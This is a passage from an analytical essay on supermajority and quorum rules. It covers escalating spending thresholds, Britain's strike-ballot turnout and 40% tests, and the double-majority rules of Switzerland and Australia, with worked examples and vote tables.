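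Their planner has to know how common each valuation is to choose the best thresholds, whereas Gersbach and Tejada's planner only has to know what the two valuations are, because the voting reveals how many people hold each. Neither approach works well for options without an order, such as a choice between a clinic, a school and a road. Even levels of spending can cause difficulty. Someone who would use a well-equipped park but not a basic one might prefer spending either 25 or 81 to spending 49, and could not decide whether to vote for an increase without guessing how high the other voters would raise spending.

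### What an organised group can gain

If voters have favourite levels of this kind and thresholds rise at each step, an organised group gains nothing by voting against its members' real preferences. Suppose honest voting stops at 49. To reach 64, the group needs a yes vote from someone who prefers 49 to 64. To stop at 36, it needs a no vote from someone who wants at least 49, because the voters who passed the last increase were enough to pass all the earlier ones. Either way, at least one member of the group ends up worse off.

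Payments between citizens remove this protection. If two citizens are keen and three are lukewarm, each keen citizen would gain 1 from the increase from 49 to 64, and each lukewarm citizen would lose 1. If the keen citizens split a payment of 1.5 to one lukewarm citizen for a yes vote, they each end up 0.25 better off, and the citizen they pay ends up 0.5 better off. The other two lose 1 each, so the total benefit falls.

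A group may also win too large an increase without any deception, because a yes vote does not measure how strongly a person feels. Suppose two citizens have a valuation of 2.8 and the other three have a valuation of 2. Total net benefit is greatest at 36, but the two with the higher valuation vote through an increase to 49. Each of them gains 0.2, while each of the other three loses 0.6.

The planner sets the levels before the vote, using estimates of the citizens' valuations. As with an impact score, a group can gain more by influencing those estimates than by casting its votes differently. Suppose the two keen citizens convince the planner that their valuation is 6 rather than 4. The first three levels become 25, 49 and 81, and two votes are now enough to reach 81. Compared with the honest result, each keen citizen gains 1.6, each lukewarm citizen loses 2.4, and the total falls from 49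 to 45.

The full procedure has about as many rounds as there are voters, so in a large electorate someone also has to decide which levels to leave out. Gersbach and Tejada suggest using a short list of levels, which might come from political parties, regions or a popular initiative. The procedure then picks the level on the list closest to the best one. A group with influence over the list could exclude any level it wanted to avoid.

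### If some people stay home

All these voting procedures assume that everyone votes. If the rule for the park requires a fixed number of yes votes, and one of the two keen citizens misses the vote on spending 49, spending stops at 36. If the rule requires a share of the votes cast, absences can raise spending instead. When two keen citizens and only one lukewarm citizen turn up, the keen ones have 67% of the vote, more than the 60% needed to spend 64.

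Voluntary voting also weakens the case for requiring a three-quarters majority when each opponent would lose three times what each supporter would gain. Krishna and Morgan find that simple majority rule maximises total benefit in large elections where voting is voluntary and costly, and that no supermajority rule does, because people with more at stake already vote at higher rates.

Suppose a proposal would give 800 people $10 each and cost 200 people $30 each, for a net benefit of $2,000. If everyone votes, it gets 80% of the vote and passes under a three-quarters rule. If the losers are three times as likely to vote, its share drops to 57%, which is enough under simple majority but not under the three-quarters rule. The losers' stronger feelings already give them extra weight through turnout, and the higher threshold adds to that weight, allowing them to block the proposal. If an organisation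 rather than strong feeling brought the losers to the polls, the threshold would add to its advantage in the same way.

### Size limits in practice

Existing rules are much simpler than these models. In Nebraska, property tax increases of more than 5% need approval in a referendum, while the legislature can decide on smaller ones, according to Gersbach and Tejada's 2017 draft, which cites work from 1995. Some homeowner associations in Irvine, California, require a larger majority for a larger increase in fees, according to a note in Gersbach's 2011 paper. Gersbach and Tejada note in their 2020 version that many constitutions require larger majorities for larger changes. None of the real rules cited in that version lets a proposal pass with less than half the vote, so they do not let minorities make small changes.

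Sponsors can get round a limit on each increase by splitting a large increase into smaller ones, just as they can with an impact score. If Nebraska's limit applied to each year separately, three annual increases of 4.9% would add up to more than 15% without a referendum. The series of votes on the park avoids this because each threshold is tied to a level of spending, so spending of 81 needs four votes whether the group gets there in one step or four. But the thresholds have to carry over from one year to the next. If 49 became the new starting level and the first increase again needed only one vote, a single keen citizen could raise spending every year.

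### Carrying out part of a proposal

Frey and Briviba (2024), in *Caring for minorities*, suggest scaling the outcome instead of the threshold. Under their Flexible Decision Rule, the larger the share of yes votes, the more strongly the government carries out the proposal. They want the result to take account of the losing side, particularly when a vote is close.

In the simplest version, a $10 million proposal with 60% support would receive $6 million. Opponents could not win by boycotting the vote, since staying home would increase the yes share. An organised group of 120 that outvoted 100 opponents would get 55% of what it asked for instead of all of it. However, a proposal with only 10% support would still get $1 million, and sponsors who expected half the vote could ask for twice as much as they wanted.

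Frey and Briviba also argue that people would have more reason to vote, because every vote changes the outcome. They would have more reason when one side is clearly ahead. With 1,001 voters and 60% support, an extra yes vote would add about $4,000 to the spending under the proportional version and, on average, far less than a cent under simple majority. But in an evenly balanced vote, it would add about $5,000 under the proportional version and an average of about $126,000 under simple majority. The proportional version therefore weakens the incentive to vote in the close contests that Frey and Briviba worry about.

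Unlike money, membership of a treaty cannot be divided in proportion to the vote. Heese analyses referendums with a looser link between votes and policy, in which the share of yes votes sets a range of policies from which a leader chooses. A narrow vote for a new tax, for instance, might authorise only low rates, while a large majority would let the government choose a higher one.

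## Britain's higher bar for strikes in important public services

From March 2017 to February 2026, a strike in Great Britain needed more support from union members if it was likely to disrupt important public services. The law judged a strike's likely impact by category, based on the jobs of the people voting, rather than by a numerical score.

Before calling a lawful strike, a union must ballot the members it will ask to take part, and a majority of those voting must be in favour. The *Trade Union Act 2016* added two tests. In every ballot, at least 50% of the members entitled to vote had to do so. If most of those members worked in "important public services", at least 40% of all members entitled to vote also had to vote yes.

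The 50% rule is a participation quorum and the 40% rule is an approval quorum. Only the 40% rule depended on the stakes. Parliament has since repealed it, but the 50% rule was still in force in December 2026.

### How the two tests combined

If 1,000 members are entitled to vote, at least 500 have to take part. If exactly 500 do, an ordinary strike needs 251 yes votes, but a strike in an important public service needed 400, which is 40% of the members and 80% of the votes. With higher turnout, 400 was a smaller share of the votes, and from 800 voters upwards the 40% test made no difference because a majority was already more than 400.

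| Members voting, out of 1,000 | Yes votes needed, ordinary service | Yes votes needed, important public service | Share of votes needed, important public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | Ballot fails | Ballot fails | – |
| 500 | 251 | 400 | 80% |
| 600 | 301 | 400 | 67% |
| 700 | 351 | 400 | 57% |
| 800 | 401 | 401 | Just over 50% |

If 450 of 1,000 members vote yes and 60 vote no, the strike passes both tests, with a turnout of 51% and yes votes from 45% of the members. If 11 of the opponents stay home, turnout falls to 49.9% and the strike fails. With the same 450 yes votes, it would go ahead if the 40% test were the only one.

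Under the abstention condition, opponents can defeat an ordinary strike by not voting only if its supporters make up 25 to 50% of the members. In important public services, the approval quorum narrowed this range to 40 to 50%, because a strike with less than 40% support failed whether or not opponents voted.

### Which services counted

The 2016 Act let ministers list services in six fields: health, the education of children under 17, fire, transport, border security and nuclear decommissioning. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Important Public Services (Health) Regulations 2017* (2017) sets out what they chose and why. In health they listed emergency, urgent and critical care, where a shortage of staff endangers patients soonest. In education they listed teachers and head teachers of children of compulsory school age, since a closed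 state school leaves families with no short-term alternative and keeps parents from work. The list also covered firefighting, border control, passenger buses and trains, air traffic control, and security at airports and ports.

The regulations left out nuclear decommissioning. According to Public Finance's *Public sector strike ballot threshold set at 40%*, the minister Nick Boles wanted more work on which of its services mattered most to the public. After a consultation, the government also dropped a plan to include ancillary workers who support the listed services.

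A union could avoid the higher bar without disputing the list, because the 40% test applied only if listed workers made up most of the electorate. If a union balloted 510 ambulance staff and 490 office workers, the test would apply. If the strike also involved another 30 office workers, the ambulance staff would be a minority of the 1,030 balloted and the test would not apply, though just as many ambulances might stand idle. The law limited this tactic because a union could ballot only members it expected to call out. A union was also exempt from the test if it reasonably believed that listed workers were not a majority.

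### The case for tying the bar to public impact

The UK government argued that a strike in these services harms people who have no part in the dispute and therefore needs more democratic legitimacy. Its impact assessment, *The Industrial Action (Important Public Services) Regulations 2016* (2016), took the 40% figure from the rules on union recognition. Under those rules, an employer had to bargain with a union only if a majority of voters and at least 40% of the workers concerned supported recognition. The assessment also cited Czech law, which requires a 50% turnout and two thirds of the votes, and Denmark's largest collective agreement, which requires the support of 75% of the people it covers.

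Ministers' favourite example was a teachers' strike in 2014, which went ahead although only 22% of the union's members had voted for it, in a ballot two years earlier. It closed about 21% of schools, according to the department's memorandum. The 50% turnout rule alone would have stopped that strike, because at 50% turnout a yes vote of 22% loses to a no vote of 28%. The example supports some minimum, and perhaps a limit on how long a ballot stays valid, but not the extra test for important services.

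The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, criticised the evidence at the consultation stage. In *Ballot thresholds in important public services* (2015), it called the description of the problem "extremely limited" and said the rationale was not clear enough to consult on. The RPC later rated the final assessment fit for purpose.

Buchanan and Tullock justified a higher threshold by the harm that a decision does to outvoted members of the group, but patients and commuters do not vote in strike ballots. A strike may harm them just as much when 90% of the members support it as when 30% do. A higher threshold helps them only by making strikes rarer. The UK government's assessment mentions the more direct approach of requiring a minimum level of service during a strike. Parliament legislated for that in 2023 and repealed the law in 2025.

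In a response to the consultation, labour lawyers argued that the category of "important public services" had no precedent in British or international law. *Trade Union Bill*, from the Institute of Employment Rights, a research body close to the unions, summarises their response. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, accepts strike restrictions in "essential services", whose interruption would endanger life, safety or health, a definition that normally excludes schools and buses. In *Pre-Strike Ballots and the Trade Union Bill 2015*, Bogg, Dukes and Novitz (2015) asked whether the thresholds amounted to denying workers the right to strike.

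The unions' basic complaint about the 40% test was that forgetting to vote had the same effect as voting no. This is true of any approval quorum, but it mattered more in strike ballots than in most votes because members had to vote by post until August 2026.

### How often each test mattered

The government's main figures come from 150 ballots held before the Act, between August 2010 and December 2015. Turnout was below 50% in about 58% of the ballots in important public services and 45% of the rest. The sample included only ballots that the media had covered, so it may not represent smaller disputes. It also does not show how many ballots would have met the turnout rule but failed the 40% test.

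Official forecasts give a rough idea of how much the 40% test added. The UK government's assessment valued the output saved by the 50% turnout rule at about £11.8 million a year, £9.1 million of it in the public sector. The 40% test would save a further £0.7 million. The gap is partly due to the turnout rule covering every strike ballot in the country. But the forecast still implies that the turnout rule would account for most of the savings, even though the argument about public harm concerned the 40% test.

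Several large ballots have since failed on turnout despite big majorities for striking. In 2019, 79% of voters in a national ballot of the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), the main civil service union, supported a strike, but turnout was 47.7%. In 2023, 84% of nurses voting in a Royal College of Nursing ballot in England supported a strike, on a turnout of about 43%. Civil Service World's *DfE strike ballot fails to hit 50% turnout threshold* (2026) reports that a ballot at the Department for Education also failed in July 2026, after which PCS asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to lower the bar.

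About 38% of members voted yes in the PCS ballot and about 36% in the nurses' ballot, so neither would have met a 40% test either. The turnout rule can block a strike that the 40% test would allow only if at least 40% of members vote yes and fewer than 10% vote no. More than 80% of the votes cast must then be yes, which is not unusual in strike ballots.

### Splitting the electorate

In its assessment, the UK government expected unions to respond by persuading more members to vote, and thought they could feasibly raise turnout by up to 25% on past levels. If that means a quarter more voters, a union that used to get 40% turnout would just reach the 50% quorum. The government admitted that habitual abstainers might be hard to persuade, and that those who did turn out might vote differently from members who already voted.

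Unions can also change which workers vote together. In Devereux Chambers' *Never mind the ballots... here's the Trade Union Act*, barristers predicted that unions would hold more ballots of single workplaces, so that low turnout at one would not prevent strikes at the others.

Suppose a union has 600 members at one employer and 400 at another. Turnout is 55% at the first and 40% at the second, so 490 of the 1,000 members vote. A single ballot fails and nobody can strike. With separate ballots, the 600 can strike and the 400 cannot.

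But if turnout at the larger employer is 65%, total turnout is 55%. A single ballot then lets all 1,000 strike, while separate ballots still exclude the 400. A union therefore has to guess its turnout before choosing between a single ballot, which lets workplaces with high turnout make up for the others, and separate ballots, which stop low turnout at some workplaces from blocking a strike everywhere.

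Unions have tried both a single ballot and separate ballots for each employer. After its single ballot failed in 2019, PCS held separate ballots in 2022, and about 100,000 members at 126 employers won the right to strike while others fell short. The nurses' union switched from separate ballots in 2022, which allowed strikes at many NHS employers but not at others, to a single ballot across England in 2023, which allowed none. The balloting method does not explain all of this, because inflation was much higher in 2022 than in 2019 and many nurses had already been on strike by mid-2023.

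Splitting an electorate leaves the quorum at 50% in each part, unlike splitting a proposal to lower its impact score. Splitting the electorate also limits the damage a boycott can do, since opponents at one employer can block a strike only there. But a boycott is easier to organise in a small electorate, because only a few colleagues need to agree to it.

### Did opponents stay home on purpose?

The turnout rule gives opponents of a strike a strong reason to abstain, because most strike ballots produce large yes majorities and opponents can expect to lose if they vote. In the Heidelberg experiment, students in that position often boycotted the vote.

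The 2019 PCS result shows how much abstention by opponents can matter. About 38% of the members voted yes and 10% voted no. The strike would have been lawful if between 4% and 53% of the non-voters had voted against it. At least 4% of them very likely opposed the strike, but this does not show that they abstained to defeat it. Many may simply have neglected to return their ballots.

There is little sign of organised boycotts like those in Italy. In a strike ballot the union campaigns for a yes vote, and opponents usually have no organisation of their own. Members also vote secretly and at home, so nobody can check whether colleagues have kept a promise to abstain.

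Figures from one national ballot suggest that many opponents of a strike vote even when abstaining would serve them better. PCS's *Ballot results December 2026* (2026) lists the results by employer, and the table shows the vote on strike action at the first four employers listed. Spoiled papers count towards turnout.

| Employer | Members | Yes | No | Spoiled | Turnout | Turnout without the no voters |
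|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acas, the conciliation service | 634 | 262 | 91 | 4 | 56.3% | 42.0% |
| Active Travel England | 16 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 68.8% | 43.8% |
| Animal and Plant Health Agency | 432 | 212 | 66 | 11 | 66.9% | 51.6% |
| Attorney General's Office | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At Acas, turnout would have fallen below half if 41 of the 91 opponents had not voted. At Active Travel England, that would have required all four opponents not to vote. At the Animal and Plant Health Agency, a boycott by the no voters would have failed, because the 212 supporters were only four short of the quorum and the 11 people who spoiled their papers also counted towards turnout.

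The national margin was much narrower. According to PCS, overall turnout across 135 employers was 50.66%, and 74% of voters supported a strike. Those who voted no made up about 13% of the members, so turnout would have fallen below half if roughly one in twenty of them had stayed home. They may not have known how close turnout was to half, but opponents who had coordinated on abstaining would not have needed to know this to keep it below that level.

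### What Parliament repealed, and what remains

The Labour government elected in 2024 said in *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016* that the 2016 Act placed unnecessary restrictions and red tape on unions. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* repeals both thresholds, but on different timetables. The 40% test ended automatically on 18 February 2026, two months after the Act passed. Britain's union federation, the TUC, lists other changes from the same date, including mandates that last 12 months and a shorter notice period before a strike.

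The clause removing the 50% rule is in the Act but has no effect until ministers bring it into force. Before deciding, they must consider how non-postal voting has affected or is likely to affect turnout, and explain to Parliament how they have done so. The Act does not require turnout to rise first.

Electronic voting had been under discussion for a decade, and the 2016 Act called for an independent review of it. Electronic and workplace voting became available for strike ballots on 25 August 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). The law firm Penningtons confirms in *August's changes to statutory balloting* (2026) that the thresholds stayed the same.

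It is unclear whether higher turnout from electronic voting would strengthen or weaken the case for repealing the 50% turnout rule. If electronic voting pushes turnout well above 50%, repeal will make little difference to most ballots. If turnout barely changes, the rule will keep blocking strikes that most voters support, which is why unions want it repealed, but repeal could allow a strike with very few members voting. The PCS ballot, whose results include electronic voting forms, was an early trial, but it cannot show how electronic voting affects turnout because nobody knows what turnout would have been by post.

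For now, a strike in an emergency service faces the same test as one in any office. In a union with 1,000 members, a strike can go ahead with 260 yes votes and 250 no votes, which the 40% test would have prevented. With 450 yes votes and 40 no votes, it fails because turnout is below 50%, although the 40% test alone would have allowed it. Parliament removed the 40% test first and left the turnout rule, which is the only one of the two that opponents can exploit by not voting.

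The delay matters to unions because of public sector pay. Mahmood (2026), in *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule*, reports that the Treasury recommended limiting next year's pay rises to 2.4%, when consumer price inflation was 3.6%. The leaders of Unite and Unison, two of the largest unions, pressed the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to drop the turnout rule, which they fear could prevent strikes over the coming pay deals. A government spokesperson replied that ministers would assess the effect of non-postal voting before repealing the rule.

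## Double majorities in Switzerland and Australia

Switzerland sets a higher bar for some decisions by requiring their supporters to be spread across the country. A change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of the people who vote and a majority of the cantons, the 26 member states of the federation. Britain's 40% test instead required more supporters for a strike in an important public service than for other strikes.

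In Switzerland, an ordinary law goes to the voters only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures against it, and it then survives if more people vote for it than against it. Constitutional changes always go to a vote, whether they come from parliament or from a citizens' initiative, and they need a majority of both voters and cantons. According to Swissinfo's *Majority of the cantons*, the result within each canton counts as that canton's vote, and six half-cantons have half a vote each. A proposal needs at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. Some treaties also need a double majority, and the Swiss are now arguing over whether their new treaties with the EU need one too.

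Neither kind of vote has a turnout quorum. *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz* puts average turnout in federal votes at 43% over four decades, so a typical Swiss vote would have been void under Italy's rule.

Let Y_j and Z_j be the yes and no votes in canton j, and let w_j be its cantonal vote, either 1 or ½. A constitutional change passes when

ΣY_j > ΣZ_j, and the cantons with Y_j > Z_j have a total w_j above 11.5.

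An opponent who stays home lowers Z_j, which can only make these conditions easier to meet. Opponents therefore have no reason to boycott a Swiss vote. They would have a reason under the turnout quorum, even though Montenegro cites the Swiss rule as a precedent for it.

A proposal's legal form decides which threshold it faces, and this can be a poor guide to the stakes. On 29 November 2026 the Swiss approved a law that makes it easier to export weapons to 36 Western countries, in some cases even while those countries are at war. As Journal21's *Bundesrat und Parlament* (2026) explains, the law needed only a popular majority, and it got 54.3%. On the same day the Swiss voted on a citizens' initiative to ban fireworks. Federal initiatives amend the constitution, so the ban also needed a majority of the cantons, and it won in all of them.

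### Ten proposals that won the people and lost the cantons

Ten Swiss proposals have won a majority of voters but failed because they did not win a majority of cantons. There were 22 cantonal votes until 1979, when Jura became a canton.

| Year | Subject | Yes vote | Cantons for | Cantons against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | Weights and measures | 50.4% | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 1955 | Price controls for tenants and consumers | 50.2% | 7 | 15 |
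| 1970 | Federal finances | 55.4% | 9 | 13 |
| 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 1975 | Economic policy | 52.8% | 11 | 11 |
| 1983 | Energy | 50.9% | 11 | 12 |
| 1994 | Support for culture | 51.0% | 11 | 12 |
| 1994 | Easier citizenship for young foreigners | 52.8% | 10 | 13 |
| 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 | 13 |
| 2020 | Companies' responsibility for harm abroad | 50.7% | 8.5 | 14.5 |

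The figures up to 1994 come from *Schweizer Kantone* (Schwyn 2011), a presentation by an official of the Federal Statistical Office. In 1975 the cantons split evenly, and the proposal failed because a tie is not a majority.

In 2020 a proposal won the popular vote by about 37,500 votes but failed in the cantons, and no proposal has done so since. An initiative to keep the population below ten million failed in June 2026 with 45.2% of the vote, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), and most cantons also rejected it. In November voters and cantons both rejected a rise in value added tax to pay for pensions.

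The first eight cases make up about 3% of the votes in which the cantons could have blocked a proposal. Linder and Vatter (2001), in *Institutions and Outcomes of Swiss Federalism*, count 261 such votes between 1848 and 1997, on 140 amendments from parliament and 121 citizens' initiatives. Schwyn's lower rate of 1.4% is based on 570 federal votes, many of them on ordinary laws, which the cantons cannot block. Since 1997, the cantons have made the difference only twice in more than a hundred votes.

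Most constitutional proposals that fail would have failed even without the double-majority rule, because voters reject them. Almost a third of parliament's 140 amendments were defeated, and fewer than one in ten of the initiatives passed. In all, a little over 100 proposals succeeded. Another eight won the popular vote but were blocked, about 7% of all the proposals that won it.

Some effects of the rule never show up in the results. Linder and Vatter observe that parliament is cautious about proposing new federal powers because it knows how hard it is to win over such different cantons. It has extended those powers through many modest amendments. Sager and Vatter (2013), in *Föderalismus contra Demokratie*, count more than half a dozen near misses in about forty years, in which a bare majority of voters and a clear majority of cantons rejected a proposal. One was the 1992 vote on joining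 the European Economic Area, which the cantons would still have blocked if a slightly higher yes vote had produced a popular majority.

Sager and Vatter call the cantons' veto final, not just a delay. Their best evidence is the citizenship proposal that the cantons vetoed in 1994, because a majority of voters rejected revised versions in 2004. On other subjects, the veto only delayed change. Voters and cantons accepted an article on economic policy in 1978, one on energy in 1990 and new articles on education in 2006.

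### How few voters can block a proposal

Opponents can block a proposal with the fewest votes by winning narrowly in the smallest cantons that together have 11.5 cantonal votes. By Schwyn's population figures for 2000, these are nine full cantons, of which Thurgau is the largest, and five half-cantons. Together they had 1.35 million of Switzerland's 7.29 million people, or 18.6%. If turnout is the same everywhere, opponents need just over half the votes in these cantons, or about 9.3% of the national vote. At a turnout of 43%, that is 4% of the electorate.

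This requires an improbable pattern of opinion, in which 14 small cantons and half-cantons are almost evenly divided and everybody in the other 12 votes yes. In the ten real cases, between 44.6% and 49.8% of voters voted no. Many people did not vote, so the shares of the electorate were much smaller. Turnout on the family article in 2013 was 46%, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums. About 25% of the electorate voted for the article and 21% against it. In 2020, 23.8% of the electorate voted yes and 23.2% voted no.

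Sager and Vatter use a narrower measure, which puts the blocking minority at less than 18% of voters in the 1994 citizenship vote. Since 47% of all voters rejected the proposal, their figure must exclude "no" votes that did not help block it, such as those in Zurich, where most people voted "yes".

An organisation that wanted to block a proposal would spend its money most effectively in small cantons. Zurich had more than 950,000 eligible voters in 2021 and Uri had slightly under 27,000, according to Schuler (2021). At average turnout, it takes about 204,000 votes to win Zurich and 5,800 to win Uri, but the two cantons count equally.

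The imbalance has grown because people moved to the cities. Zurich has about five times as many inhabitants as in 1848 and Geneva six times as many, while Appenzell Innerrhoden has hardly grown. In the count of cantons, one vote in Uri cancelled out 17 in Zurich in 1848 and, Linder and Vatter report, 34 by 2001. For Appenzell Innerrhoden the ratio was 11 in 1848 and 38 by 1993, according to a reform proposal in the Swiss parliament reproduced by entscheidsuche.ch (1993). Sager and Vatter put it at 44 twenty years later. Linder and Vatter estimate that the smallest possible blocking minority shrank from more than 11.5% of the population in 1880 to 9% when they wrote.

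### Whom the rule favours

Switzerland adopted the double majority in 1848, a year after a short civil war in which the larger, liberal cantons defeated an alliance of conservative Catholic ones. The losers feared that the winners would outvote them on everything. Buchanan and Tullock's argument for higher thresholds leaves out predictable minorities like this one.

The double majority still protects many of the same places. Sager and Vatter examined the nine cases up to 2013. Schwyz, Aargau and the two Appenzell half-cantons were on the winning side every time, rejecting all nine proposals, while Lucerne, Uri, Obwalden, Nidwalden and Schaffhausen rejected eight. Zurich lost every time. Of the four that always won, however, only Schwyz had belonged to the defeated alliance, and Aargau is one of the most populous cantons. The dividing line has moved from religion towards town and country.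 It was still partly religious in 1955, when Ticino was the only strongly Catholic canton to support price controls, according to Swissvotes.

Many of the same cantons appear on the winning side on subjects from energy to citizenship, which suggests a lasting regional difference in outlook. If organised groups had been winning over small cantons one campaign at a time, the cantons on the winning side would probably vary more with the subject.

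Zurich has lost every time the people and the cantons disagreed, but it rarely loses other votes. Schwyn also calculated how often each canton voted differently from the national result on all kinds of proposal. Between 2001 and 2011, Zurich was on the losing side in 2.4% of votes, while Schwyz, a small canton, was on the losing side in 20.5%.

The rule does not help other minorities, and it harms some of them. French-speaking Neuchâtel and Italian-speaking Ticino each lost in eight of the nine cases. Jura has lost every time since it became a canton. Sager and Vatter conclude that the rule works as its founders intended for the rural cantons of central and eastern Switzerland, but does not adequately protect the language minorities from the German-speaking majority. They find its legitimacy unsatisfactory for that reason.

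The double majority did not protect the mountain cantons in March 2012, when voters approved an initiative to cap second homes at 20% of the housing in each municipality. The cap would mainly affect places that depend on tourism. In Valais, 73.8% voted no, but the initiative won 50.6% nationally, then the lowest winning share for any initiative. The Swiss government's official result gives it 13.5 cantons to 9.5 (Bundesrat 2012). The people with most to lose were a majority in their own cantons, but too few cantons voted no to block the initiative.

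A minority scattered across the country has even less protection. In March 2021 the Swiss voted to ban full facial coverings in public, which few people in Switzerland wear. According to the Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes*, the ban carried 18 of the 23 cantonal votes and won 51.2% of the vote on a turnout of 51.4%, or about 26% of the electorate. A 55% threshold would have stopped both the ban and the second-homes cap. It would also have stopped nine of the ten proposals that the cantons blocked, all except the 1970 proposal on federal finances.

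### Whether the cantons stop a passing minority

A double majority can stop an organised group whose supporters are concentrated in one place, but it may not stop one whose supporters are spread out. In the first section's electorate of one city and nine districts, suppose that 120 people vote yes, 100 vote no and the other 780 stay home. If all 120 supporters live in the city and the opponents are spread evenly across the electorate, the proposal carries only one of the ten places and fails. If the supporters are spread evenly too, they outnumber opponents by 66 to 55 in the city and by six to five in each district, so the proposal wins everywhere with the support of 12% of the electorate.

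A double majority can stop a faction that is strong in one region, such as an industry with all its factories in two cantons, but it does not stop a national organisation whose members vote everywhere while most people stay home. Low turnout makes such an organisation dangerous, and the Swiss rule does not take turnout into account.

The ten blocked proposals do not look like attempts at capture. Parliament put forward eight of them, after they had passed both the National Council, whose seats follow population, and the Council of States, where each full canton has two seats and each half-canton one. A faction would need a great deal of support or remarkable luck to get a proposal through both chambers and then win a popular vote. The other two, the initiatives of 1955 and 2020, began with a collection of signatures and won less than 51% of the vote. Either could have been the work of a well-organised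 minority, but the vote totals are not enough to tell. Low turnout was not the reason the cantons rejected the 2020 initiative, since the same split among them would have defeated it even if every citizen had voted.

The rule may deter capture by discouraging narrow interests from trying. Swissinfo makes a related point in *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system*, noting that Switzerland has no constitutional court and that the sponsors of extreme initiatives know they must persuade most of the cantons. But nobody can count proposals that were never made, and the rule also discourages reforms that most people would have liked.

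The small cantons can use their extra weight to block a change but not to impose one, because a proposal also needs a majority of voters. Three proposals failed because most voters rejected them, even though most cantons accepted them: proportional representation in 1910, civil defence in 1957 and tighter asylum rules in 2002.

### Reforms, and the case for leaving the rule alone

Defenders of the rule see it as part of the compromise that keeps the country together. A 1995 parliamentary text, reproduced by entscheidsuche.ch, argues that a country as varied as Switzerland needs counterweights to majority rule. Without them, it says, the cantons of the populous central plateau would outvote the poorer mountain and border regions, and those regions would drift away from the federation. The text adds that the people and the cantons can realistically disagree only when the popular majority is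 between 50 and 55%.

The record supports that last claim, with the slight exception of 1970. But the rule does not test the size of the popular majority, since the second-homes initiative passed with only 50.6%. According to Swissinfo, the political scientist Adrian Vatter told Swiss radio and television that the cantonal majority is about federalism and protecting small conservative cantons, not about democracy. On that view, the rule is not defective just because it sometimes overrides a majority, though one can still ask whether the cantons of 1848 are the right units to protect. Linder and Vatter have particular doubts about the rule in foreign policy, where it favours opponents of closer ties with other countries.

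Critics have suggested many changes, and Sager and Vatter (2013), in *Diverse Reformideen*, sort through them. Some would give larger cantons more votes, or extra weight to the big cities or to the French- and Italian-speaking regions. Sager and Vatter object that most of these ideas abandon the equality of the cantons, and they find that even small changes in the weights have large effects. Three other proposals keep the cantons equal:

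- Only a two-thirds majority of the cantons could override the people.
- A popular majority of at least 55% would be enough by itself, which is Sager and Vatter's own suggestion.
- When people and cantons disagree, the larger majority in percentage terms would prevail. This is Wolf Linder's idea.

These reforms would have had very different effects on the ten cases. The two-thirds rule would have let through every proposal except the price controls of 1955, which 15 of 22 cantons rejected. The 55% rule would have let through only the 1970 finance proposal. Linder's rule would have let through the proposals on education in 1973 and economic policy in 1975. Each won 52.8% of voters, a larger share than that of the cantons against it, which was 52.3% in 1973 and 50% in 1975. His rule would not have changed the result in 2013, when 54.3% of voters supported the family article but 56.5% of the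 cantons opposed it.

According to the 1993 text, even a two-thirds rule would in theory let as little as 17.4% of the electorate block a proposal, about double the existing minimum.

The Swiss parliament has repeatedly refused to weaken the cantonal majority rule. In 2003 the National Council rejected a reform by 97 votes to 69, after its committee's majority said that eight narrow cases were no cause for alarm (Hirter, *Vorstösse zur Abschwächung des klassischen Ständemehrs*). Another attempt, after the defeat of the family article, failed by 113 votes to 58 (Bühlmann 2014, *Ausbalancierung des Föderalismus (Pa.Iv. 13.417)*). The Greens tried again the day after the 2020 vote (Année Politique Suisse, *Qualifiziertes Ständemehr bei Doppelmehr-Abstimmungen*). Any reform would also need a double majority, so enough of the cantons that benefit from the rule would have to vote to weaken it.

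### Australia's record

Australia borrowed the double majority from Switzerland in its constitution of 1901. Under section 128, an amendment that Parliament proposes must win a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. People in the territories count only towards the national total, and they could not vote in referendums until an amendment in 1977. Ordinary laws never go to the voters, so Australia has no popular vote with a lower threshold to compare with this one.

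Section 128 also requires any amendment that changes a state's borders or reduces its share of seats in Parliament to win a majority in that state, however the other states vote. If Switzerland had had a similar rule for the cantons a proposal harms most, Valais might have stopped the limit on second homes. But someone would have had to decide which cantons qualified, whereas it is seldom unclear which states a change to borders or seats affects.

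The Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Background* counts 42 proposals, of which eight passed and five won the national vote but not enough states. Voters have since rejected two proposals in 1999 and one in 2023, bringing the total to 45. The state requirement alone therefore defeated 11% of proposals, compared with about 3% for the cantonal requirement in Switzerland. Without it, Australia would have adopted 13 amendments rather than eight.

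| Year | Subject | Yes vote | States in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Aviation | 53.6% | 2 of 6 |
| 1946 | Marketing of farm products | 50.6% | 3 of 6 |
| 1946 | Industrial employment | 50.3% | 3 of 6 |
| 1977 | Simultaneous elections for both houses | 62.2% | 3 of 6 |
| 1984 | Simultaneous elections for both houses | 50.6% | 2 of 6 |

Because Australia has an even number of states, a majority means four of the six, or 67%, while a Swiss proposal needs about 52% of the cantonal votes. In 1974 the Australian government asked voters to lower the requirement to half the states, but only 48% of voters and one state agreed. Under that rule, three of the five proposals that won a national majority but not enough states would have passed, including one from 1977.

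The 1977 vote is the clearest case of a blocking minority in either country. The proposal would have required House of Representatives and Senate elections to be held on the same day, and 62.2% of voters supported it. State figures from Electoral Geography show majorities against it in Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania. The 1.06 million no votes in those three states were 14% of all valid votes. The other 1.76 million no votes had no effect because they were cast in states that voted yes. The proposal would have passed if 9,211 people in Western Australia had voted yes instead of no.

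With that year's electorate, the smallest blocking minority was about 10.6%, just over half the voters in Tasmania, Western Australia and South Australia. That is close to the Swiss figure, although Switzerland has many more cantons than Australia has states. In Switzerland, popular majorities that lose the cantons have always been narrow, but in Australia, with only six states, a 62% majority failed in 1977.

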